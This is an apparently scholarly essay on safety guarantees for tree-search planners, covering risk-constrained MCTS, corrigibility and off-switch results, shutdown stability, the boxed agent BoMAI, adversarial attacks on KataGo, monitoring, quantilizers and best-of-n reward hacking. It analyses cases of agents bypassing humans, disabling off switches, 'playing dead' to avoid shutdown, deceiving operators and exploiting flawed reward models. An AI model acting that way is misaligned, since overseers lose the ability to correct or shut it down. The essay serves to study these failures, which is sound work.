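An average cost below the limit can still hide a rare catastrophe. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, therefore constrain the CVaR of the total cost. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, adjusts a multiplier at each node and penalizes actions with a high estimated CVaR. Their theorem says that if the estimate is within the limit, the true CVaR is within ε of the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, once every internal node has at least

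4 ln(2K/δ) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

visits. Here K is the number of constraints and 1 − α is the fraction of worst cases.

For one constraint on the CVaR of the worst 10 percent of cases, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 148,000 visits per node. In a deterministic binary tree with ten decisions, the deepest decision level has 512 nodes, so the search needs at least 76 million simulations. Even then, it could miss the disaster from the start of this section. With costs scaled to between 0 and 1, a disaster with cost 1 and probability 0.001 adds only 0.01 to this CVaR, well within the tolerance of 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 15 million visits per node.

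The proof also has gaps. It treats the simulations from a node as independent draws from one distribution, which they are not inside a search tree, and it uses the same number for the sample size and the length of the plan. The formula is a reasonable guide to how many samples a fixed policy needs, but the paper does not prove that it holds for the search.

A second planner, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin of ε₀/((1 − α)√N) to the estimate after N visits to allow for model errors. Its theorem limits the probability of a violation to 2/T² + 2 exp(−2ε₀²) after T simulations. The second term does not shrink with more search, and reducing it to 5 percent requires an ε₀ of about 1.36. With that value and α = 0.9, which corresponds to the worst 10 percent of cases, the margin exceeds the cost range until a node has about 180 visits and falls to 0.1 only after about 18,000.

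Zhang and colleagues tested both planners in a driving simulator. On the highway task, the reported CVaR was 0.24 for W-MCTS, 0.30 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.70 for ordinary tree search. The limit was 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20-step plan. If the reported figures are averages per step, all three planners exceeded the limit, and if they are totals, all three were far below it. The test therefore shows which planner took less risk but gives little evidence of how well either one enforces a limit.

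### Why CVaR and step-by-step backup conflict

Expected cost can be computed by backing up values one step at a time because the probability-weighted average of the expected costs at the next step is the overall expected cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lacks this property, since taking the CVaR of the next step's CVaRs does not generally give the CVaR of the total cost.

Suppose a planner tosses a fair coin and loses nothing on heads. After tails, it must either accept a loss of 0.7 or toss again and lose 1 if the second toss is also tails. Its objective is to minimize the CVaR of its loss over the worst half of cases.

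| Choice after tails | CVaR before the first toss | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Toss again | 0.5 | 1 |

Before the first toss, the best plan is to toss again after tails, because this leads to a cost of 1 in only a quarter of cases. Once tails has come up, however, CVaR favours paying 0.7. Economists call such a reversal time inconsistency. A search that backs up CVaR one step at a time would choose to pay and miss the plan that is best from the start. A CVaR limit is just as hard to pass down the tree. Tossing again after tails satisfies a limit of 0.5 at the start, but its CVaR once tails has come up is 1. CVaR-MCTS subtracts estimated CVaRs from the remaining budget as it moves down the tree, and its theorems do not show that this preserves the limit at the root.

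Adding the accumulated cost to the state can avoid the problem for some objectives. For a chance constraint, the planner can assign a cost of 1 at the end of any run whose total exceeds the threshold, and limit the expected value of this final cost. But the state space becomes larger, and the search gets no signal until the end of a run.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk avoids the conflict because an exponential turns a sum of costs into a product:

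exp(β(c₁ + c₂)) = exp(βc₁) × exp(βc₂)

Under entropic risk, costs already incurred multiply every remaining option by the same factor, so they cannot change which option is best. In the coin example, β = 1 favours tossing again both before the first toss and after tails, while β = 2 favours paying 0.7 at both times. Santos and colleagues describe entropic risk as the only risk measure that allows such step-by-step calculation. As β approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary average.

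With discounting, the planner has to replace β with βγ^h at depth h, because discounting shrinks later costs and the risk they carry. For γ = 0.9, a β of 25 at the root falls to about 3 after 20 steps, so the planner is much less risk-averse about distant costs.

The convergence proof by Santos and colleagues uses polynomial bonuses and holds for random transitions. For a single node, the error bound contains the factor exp(2βR), where R bounds the size of the costs. With β = 25 and R = 1, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹. Even if we ignore every other constant, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 3 × 10⁴⁵ simulations.

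The experiments used 5,000 simulations and a fixed bonus constant of 0.3 instead of the constants in the theorem. In one task, a robot packed groceries into bags while trying not to crush or spill anything. Over 500 episodes, the number of accidents fell from 40 at β = 1 to 7 at β = 25. An older method that tracks accumulated costs did about as well, with 40 and 5 accidents respectively. On two problems small enough to solve exactly, the search came close to the optimal entropic risk in nearly every configuration.

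### When the simulator is wrong

All these risk measures depend on the simulator's own probabilities. If the simulator gives a disaster too low a probability, more simulations only make the risk estimate converge on the wrong value. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Robust-Power-UCT, a tree search that backs up the worst expected value over all transition probabilities within a chosen distance of the observed frequencies.

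Suppose an action led to a state worth 10 in 90 percent of simulations and to a state worth 0 in the rest. The ordinary estimate of the action's value is 9. If the true probabilities may differ from the observed ones by up to 0.2, the worst case is a 70 percent chance of reaching the better state, and the robust estimate is 7. But the search has no estimated value for a state it has never sampled, so the robust estimate accounts for an unseen disaster only if the designer gives unsampled states a pessimistic value.

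Dam, Panaganti and colleagues prove that after n simulations, the estimated value at the root approaches the worst-case value with an error of order n^(−1/2). They call the bound's dependence on tree depth and the numbers of states and actions "not decodable", so nobody can use it to choose a simulation budget. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on how far the real environment can be from the model. If the real environment is beyond that limit, the robust value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the reward the agent will receive.

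In tests on FrozenLake, the planner assumed that each move would slip with probability 0.3. The table gives the success rate when the real probability was lower than, equal to or higher than 0.3. The robust planners differ in how they measure distance between probabilities.

| Planner | Real slip 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
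| Chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

Two of the robust planners did much better than the ordinary search even when the assumed probability was correct. With a correct model, robustness should give no advantage over exact planning, so the ordinary search was probably far from optimal at this budget. Part of the gain may therefore come from compensating for a weak search rather than a wrong simulator.

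## Which safety properties survive when exact planning is replaced by search

Constrained and risk-averse planners build safety into the search. Many safety arguments instead assume an exact planner and prove something about the actions it would choose. Exact planning is infeasible on large problems, so these arguments apply to real systems only if their conclusions still hold when the planner makes errors.

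### Value, behaviour and incentives

How much an error matters depends on the kind of guarantee. Guarantees about value degrade gradually. If the agent loses at most x compared with the best possible policy, and search loses a further ε, the total loss is at most x + ε.

Other claims are about behaviour, for example that the agent never disables its off switch. The proof usually shows that disabling the switch has a lower value than some alternative, so a planner that picks the exact maximum never disables it. If the difference in value is only 0.001, a planner with an error of 0.01 may disable the switch every time.

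Claims about incentives survive only in part when search replaces exact planning. Whether an agent would gain by resisting shutdown depends on the problem and is the same for any planner. But an agent that plans by search acts on estimated values, and errors in those estimates can make resistance look beneficial when it isn't.

### How little near-optimality rules out

Suppose the best policy is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a planner guarantees a value within 0.01 of the best. The agent may then follow a plan that earns 1 in 99 percent of runs and 0 in the rest. It may also follow a plan that does a small harm every time. If a delivery robot's reward falls by 0.005 when it breaks a vase, an exact planner steers it around the vase whenever the detour reduces reward by less than that, but a planner within 0.01 of the optimum can let it break a vase on every trip. The harm to the vase's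 owner may be far greater than this penalty reflects.

A near-optimal policy can also lose all reward beyond the effective horizon. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are spread evenly over time, a policy can earn nothing after the first 459 steps and still be within 1% of the optimal value.

A guarantee that applies to each decision separately is even weaker. If each decision may lose up to 0.01 of the total value in expectation, the agent can take a 1 percent chance of losing everything each time. After 100 decisions, the probability that it has lost everything is 63 percent.

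### When a value gap is large enough

A claim that the agent avoids a forbidden action still holds under search if the action is bad enough. Let Δ be the value the agent loses by taking the action and then acting optimally. If all the search's estimates are within α of the true values, the search never chooses the action when Δ is greater than 2α.

Most planning theorems bound only the expected loss. If the agent takes the forbidden action with probability p, its expected loss is at least pΔ. A planner with an expected loss of at most ε therefore has

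p ≤ ε / Δ

For ε = 0.01, a gap of 0.5 limits the probability to 2 percent, while a gap of 0.01 gives no limit. Reducing the probability further requires a smaller ε, which can take much more computation. On the hidden-leaf problem with γ = 0.9, each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of calls needed by about 4 million.

Over T decisions, the limits on the probability of taking the forbidden action add up to Tε/Δ if the planner's guarantee holds in every state, as it does for sparse sampling. If the guarantee covers only the value at the start, discounting makes the limit weaker with every step. At γ = 0.9, the limit at step 100 is about 38,000 times higher than at the start.

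A designer can widen the gap more effectively by penalizing the action directly than by penalizing a disaster it might cause. If the disaster follows the action one time in a thousand, penalizing the disaster widens the gap by only a thousandth of the penalty, and the search may never sample the disaster.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses direct penalties to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The agent's objective combines five scores, for deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are set far enough apart that task reward can't compensate for a safety violation. For a single decision, the probability of a violation is at most

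(planner error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the three Δs are safety margins that follow from the weights, and model error is the largest error in the learned objective. With margins of 1 and a planner error of 0.01, the bound is 3 percent. A model error of 0.01 raises it to 15 percent.

The version for many decisions is much weaker. Each margin must exceed the most that later rounds could add to the objective, which is possible with the weights in the required order only if γ is below 1/9. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, it is about 1.1 billion for ten rounds, so the theorem gives no useful limit unless the errors are extremely small.

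### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 on average. A rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9. In general, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

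The proof shows that waiting is the "unique optimal action", so a robot that plans exactly waits. If its planning has errors, whether it waits depends on the gap in value between waiting and acting, which is 0.1 here. If the robot is 99.9 percent sure that the action is good, the gap falls to 0.001. A search that draws 100 possible utilities from this belief has a 90 percent chance of drawing only good ones. When that happens, it scores acting and waiting equally, and even a tiny penalty for waiting makes the robot bypass the human.

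Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gap shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. The table gives the gap when the robot's belief about the action's utility is a normal distribution with mean 1.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Gap in favour of waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000018 |

If the robot's belief is correct, bypassing the human does very little harm on average when the gap is this small. But an off switch matters most when the belief is wrong, and the gap is then an unreliable measure of the harm because it depends on that belief. A designer could widen the gap by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

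Human error narrows the gap further. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human make the wrong choice with some probability, and they allow any belief about the action's utility. The robot still picks the action with the exact highest expected value. The formula in their main theorem contains a misprint, but the version in its proof can be applied to the first example, where the action is good with probability 0.9. If the human chooses correctly with probability r, waiting is worth

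0.9 × r − 0.1 × (1 − r) = r − 0.1

and its advantage over acting at once is r − 0.9. A human who errs 5 percent of the time reduces the gap from 0.1 to 0.05. At 10 percent the two options tie, and beyond that even an exact planner bypasses the human. A planner that may lose up to 0.01 is certain to wait only if the human errs less than 9 percent of the time.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only if the robot is uncertain. The robot's uncertainty therefore has to outweigh both the human's errors and its own planning errors.

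### Shutdown by every near-optimal policy

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, give a shutdown result that covers near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. They assume that in a given MDP, every policy within ε of the optimum shuts down within N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, with one exception described below.

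The shutdown guarantee assumes a value gap, meaning that any policy that takes more than N steps to shut down must be at least ε worse than the optimum in some state. Suppose that shutting down gives a reward of 1, waiting gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Among policies that shut down with the same probability at every step, those within 0.01 of the optimum take at most about 2 steps on average, and those within 0.1 take at most about 12. In this example, a larger planning error delays shutdown but does not prevent it.

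The exception is what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". A small change to the environment can add a state that looks almost like shutdown but that the agent has a small probability of leaving. In their example, near-optimal policies go to this state and never shut down. Gunter and colleagues also point out that an agent can meet their definition and still resist shutdown for a while, and that the changes their theorem permits may be too small to matter in practice.

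Some arguments that AI is dangerous depend on exact planning too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses results by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown because shutdown closes off options. These results are about optimal policies, so they do not by themselves show that an agent with limited search will resist shutdown.

### An agent in a sealed room

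*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent designed to have no reason to seek power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and plans only for the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give no reward. The agent's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before its actions can affect the outside world, so power outside the room cannot increase them.

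BoMAI maximizes exactly in two steps, first choosing the most probable model of the world given its experience and then the policy with the highest expected reward in that model. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor. This guarantee is about value, and it weakens gradually as planning errors grow. By the same argument, a search that loses at most ε per episode in the chosen model would eventually earn no more than ε less per episode than the mentor.

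The safety theorem concerns BoMAI's world model. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which someone outside the room could alter later. It would then have a reason to influence that person. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize models that need a lot of memory to predict an episode, on the assumption that tracking events outside the room takes extra memory. They prove that as the penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only "benign" models approaches 1. In a benign model, the reward does not depend on anything the agent causes outside the room.

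This proof works for any policy, so it still holds if search replaces the exact planner. It does not hold if the agent also uses approximate search to find the most probable model, as any practical version would have to.

Even with a benign model and exact planning, BoMAI can cause harm that it has no incentive to cause. If two answers earn the same reward but one leads the operator to do something harmful after leaving the room, BoMAI may give either, because it breaks ties arbitrarily. Random search errors are unlikely to add up to a plan for gaining power, because nothing steers them toward one. Systematic errors are more worrying. If the search used a value network trained on tasks that rewarded influence over people, the network could also score such influence highly inside the room.

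The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before the models become benign. For the episodes before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They describe BoMAI as "wildly intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

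Go gives a practical test of how reliable a strong search is in the worst case. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, combines a neural network with a search like AlphaZero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network without limit, but in the game it could only play legal moves.

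Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. They then trained a second attacker, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table gives the second attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

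| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. More search clearly helped, but KataGo still lost most games even with 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With 4,096 simulations it is already much stronger than the best human players.

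Human amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a game it lost, often until one move before the capture. Its simulator was perfect, because the rules of Go are known exactly, but its network evaluated these positions incorrectly. A search that relies on such a network can repeat the same error in millions of simulations.

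KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of games when that version used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5 percent when it used 100,000.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. The table gives the results with 65,536 simulations per move.

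| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

In the second defence, each new version of the program learned to beat the latest attacker, usually in more than 95 percent of games. But the final attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computation, won 42 percent of games. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4 percent when it ran 4,096. Training and search together can therefore stop some attacks that neither stops alone.

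KataGo's strength is an average over the positions that arise when it plays itself or ordinary opponents. An attacker can steer every game towards positions that rarely arise otherwise, so a very low average error rate doesn't limit how often KataGo loses. The planning theorems in earlier sections bound the expected loss on each problem they cover, but none of them covers KataGo's search with a network that can be badly wrong. The ring attack shows that a program can find problems that mislead a search in a game people actually play, as well as in artificial problems built for that purpose, such as the D-chain.

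### Average performance with monitoring

A system may not need a worst-case guarantee if it performs well on average and someone watches for failures. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 decisions, and a monitor catches 99 percent of those choices. If the planner and monitor fail independently, one decision in a million causes harm.

Nayebi shows that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate a safety condition. Nayebi concludes that practical oversight has to restrict the kinds of agents it covers, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi favours the last two because people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agents they build. The result doesn't rule out proofs about a particular agent, and Nayebi also shows that checking safety over a limited number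 of steps is feasible.

The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes independence. A monitor that relied on KataGo's own confidence would have missed the ring attack until it was too late. People also missed it. Many professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. People who know about the attack can easily see it coming, so a monitor with different blind spots could do better, but it would have to step in before the position was lost.

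Monitoring also works best when people can learn from failures. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources compared with finding a new one. If nobody is actively looking for weaknesses and each failure does limited damage, developers can correct mistakes as they appear, so good average performance with monitoring may well be enough. Cohen and colleagues accept this approach for a boxed agent that deceives its operator, because they do not consider that failure dangerous. They reject it for failures that threaten human survival, because the first such failure could leave nobody to correct it.

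## Limited search as a mild form of optimization, and how it fades with more compute

Search errors can break a safety argument that assumes exact planning, but they might help when the planner's objective is slightly wrong. An exact planner finds the highest-scoring action even if the high score comes from a mistake in the objective. A search that stops early and stays near a trusted prior policy, such as one that imitates careful people, may never find that action. Like a short planning horizon, this limits how hard the agent optimizes. Mild optimization does this by design, choosing a good option without searching for the highest-scoring one.

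How much protection this gives depends on how much more often the search picks a harmful action than its prior would.

### Quantilizers

The best-known mild optimizer is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood.

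With q = 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and the rest get probability zero. For any q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If human traders would crash a market in one decision in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so in at most one in 100,000, whatever errors its utility function contains, while a maximizer with the same utility function might do so every time.

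*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee. If a strategy picks some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Among strategies within this limit, the quantilizer scores highest because it gives the top actions as much probability as the limit allows.

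The guarantee assumes that actions can have hidden harms but no large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the base distribution's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful actions, and the average falls to −100. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

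Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the objective rewarded leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only one the theory covered.

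### The best of n samples

A flat search that draws n actions from the prior and returns the one with the highest score has a similar limit. It can return an action only if that action is among the n samples. For an action with prior probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. The search therefore picks any action at most n times as often as the prior does. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives

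expected harm of best-of-n ≤ n × expected harm of the prior

This limit holds however the program calculates its scores, provided that harm is never negative. The search nearly reaches the limit when the harmful action is rare and scores highest. For example, with p = 0.0001 and n = 100, the search picks that action 0.995 percent of the time, and the limit is 1 percent.

A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n almost as good as a quantilizer. When both are limited to ten times the prior's harm, the quantilizer's choice ranks on average at the 95th percentile of the prior, and the best of ten samples ranks at the 91st. Raising n from 10 to 1,000 moves the average rank only from the 91st percentile to the 99.9th, while the limit on harm rises a hundredfold. On many tasks, the gain in rank doesn't justify the higher limit on harm, but a large n may be the only option when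 just one sample in a thousand solves the problem, as with a difficult proof.

The limit weakens quickly if the program makes a selection at every step of a plan. Each step can multiply the probability of a given action by up to n, so D steps can multiply the probability of a given sequence by up to n^D. With ten samples at each of eight steps, the maximum factor is 100 million. If each action in a harmful eight-step sequence has a prior probability of 7.5 percent and always scores highest, sampling from the prior produces the whole sequence about once in a billion runs, but the search produces it in 0.7 percent of runs.

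Drawing ten complete plans and taking the best keeps the factor at 10 but is a much weaker search. The factor also stays at n if the harm from each step doesn't depend on earlier steps, because the harms then add up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to MDPs, with a polynomial-time algorithm. The assumption excludes plans whose steps are harmless separately but harmful together.

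### How quickly PUCT leaves its prior

PUCT does not sample from its prior, so the best-of-n bound does not apply to it. Its visit counts approximately follow a policy that balances value against closeness to the prior. The weight on closeness, λ_N, shrinks as the number of visits N grows. According to *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, the corresponding weight for UCT shrinks at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

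Suppose a trusted prior gives an ordinary action a probability of 0.99 and a rare, harmful one 0.01. The ordinary action has a value of 0.5, but a mistake in the objective gives the harmful one a value of 0.7.

The table gives the rare action's probability under each method. The PUCT column uses the earlier formula for the balancing policy, with c = 1.25 and both values fixed throughout the search.

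| Visits or samples | λ_N | PUCT | Best-of-n | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.329 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.170 | 19% | 39% | 10% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 78% | 99.97% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 98% | nearly 100% | 10% |

PUCT is the mildest of the three at 10 visits, but by 50 it is less mild than the quantilizer. From about 146 visits on, the harmful action has the larger share of visits, so a program that plays the most visited action always picks it. *when to use quantilization* makes a similar point about agents that maximize a mixture of reward and closeness to the base distribution. These agents tend to settle on one action, and nothing limits how harmful it is.

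A smaller prior probability does not help once λ_N falls below 0.2, the amount by which the rare action's value exceeds the ordinary one's. This happens at about 35 visits. At 800 visits, the policy would give the rare action a probability of 78 percent even if its prior probability were one in a million.

In a real search, a low prior also delays the first visit. If untried actions start with a value of 0, PUCT first tries the rare action after about 1,800 visits. It then finds the value of 0.7 and chooses only that action until about visit 85,000. A low prior can therefore delay the discovery of an error in the objective, but it offers little protection afterwards.

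### When more optimization makes results worse

Limiting optimization helps only if searching harder for high scores eventually leads to worse results. Some disappointment is unavoidable when picking the option with the highest estimate, because that estimate is often too high, as in planning with an inaccurate model. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an auction, where the winner has often overestimated the item's value.

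The curse alone does not make more search harmful. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 100 options then has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8, which is still far better than a random option's average of 0. More search lowers the chosen option's average true value only if the very highest scores come mainly from errors.

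Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose a reward model, a network trained to score answers, gives normally distributed scores to both kinds. If right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The turning point is roughly

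n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

When the mean scores of right and wrong answers are one unit apart and the standard deviation for right answers is 1, the turning point is about 3,000 samples if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but about 7 if it is 1.5. Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for a decline were common.

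### Evidence from language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton popularized a way to measure this effect in 2022. Researchers train a weaker proxy on the preferences of a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true objective. They then select answers by proxy score and measure how the gold score changes.

Khalaf and colleagues used this design with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and small proxy models, some of them trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was not to optimize at all. In a separate test, they made the proxy wrong only on the top 5 percent of answers. From about 50 samples onwards, a softer selection rule tuned on the true reward achieved about 10 percent more reward than best-of-n.

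They also state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose answers are good if their proxy score lies between the 30th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good answer is 50 percent with one sample, 55 percent with two, 12 percent with ten and almost 100 percent with 10,000. A user who sees performance fall therefore cannot be sure it will keep falling.

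*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the decline on reasoning questions with known answers. A language model with 3 billion parameters produced up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model chose among them. The paper's remedy, "caution", lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the language model's typical answers.

| Task | Best accuracy at any n | n = 512 | n = 512 with caution |
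|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

On the last two tasks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did better still, with 11.9 and 22.1 percent. Staying close to the prior helped more on those tasks than using the reward model's scores. The model in this test was small and its errors were only wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a stronger system or how much harm it would do.

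Selecting at each step can also reduce accuracy. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that search guided by a scoring model beat repeated sampling on mathematics problems when there were few samples, but fell behind as the number grew. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove that the longer a dead-end line of reasoning gets, the more likely it is to receive a misleadingly high score. Their search method, which allows for plausible errors in the scores, improved results by 17 to 35 percent on average.

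### A cap that does not depend on the budget

Some newer methods can draw more samples without optimizing harder. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n gets worse beyond some n and presents an alternative that does not. The alternative penalizes selection rules that move far from the prior.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a simpler rule that draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. For large N, this is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The win rate is how often the chosen answer beats a random one. Suppose the reward model misranks one in a thousand random pairs of answers. Under best-of-N, the resulting error in the win rate can reach 10 percent with 100 samples and 100 percent with 1,000. Under the new rule with M fixed at 100, the error is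 at most about 10 percent, however many answers the program draws.

The budget of an ordinary search doesn't have this kind of stability. A company that buys faster computers may increase its planner's simulations from 50 to 800 to improve performance, and in the PUCT example this raises the harmful action from 19 to 78 percent. An inspector can also check a fixed q by reading the program, but working out how much protection a small budget gives would require knowing the size of the error in the objective, which nobody knows.

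### When search trains the prior

AlphaZero trains its policy network to imitate the results of its searches, so each search starts from a prior that earlier searches have changed. If the network in the PUCT example exactly learns the policy produced by each 50-visit search, the harmful action's probability rises from 1 percent to 19, 49, 72 and then 86 percent. After these four short searches, the probability is higher than after one search with 800 visits.

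If a model already imitates the best of ten samples from an original model, the best of ten of its own samples is exactly equivalent to the best of 100 from the original, and a third round makes it the best of 1,000. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes several methods that train a model to match best-of-n with a single sample, mainly to save computation. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) trains a model for use with best-of-n. With n = 100, its formula gives an answer at the 99th percentile of reward about 12,000 times the weight of one at the 90th, which encourages the model to produce rare answers with extreme scores.

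A developer can avoid this by keeping the trusted prior fixed and measuring every later policy against it, but the agent then loses much of what made AlphaZero strong.

### Mistakes that have nothing to do with the objective

A weak search can also miss dangers that the objective scores correctly, such as a rare disaster that none of its simulations reaches. These errors are not biased towards safe actions. UCT has no trusted prior, so when it stops very early its choice is close to random, which is safe only where random actions are safe.

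The best-of-n bound partly answers this objection. It holds even if the scores are meaningless, so a poor search can make a safe prior at most n times as harmful. The prior must still be safe enough for the number of decisions the agent will make. If the prior causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one every 10,000 decisions on average.

Checking the prior is harder than checking q. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution, and a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* points out that language models learn what people do partly from fiction. A quantilizer might also hand its task to an unrestricted maximizer. It will rarely do this if people almost never would, but the cap does not cover what the maximizer does next.
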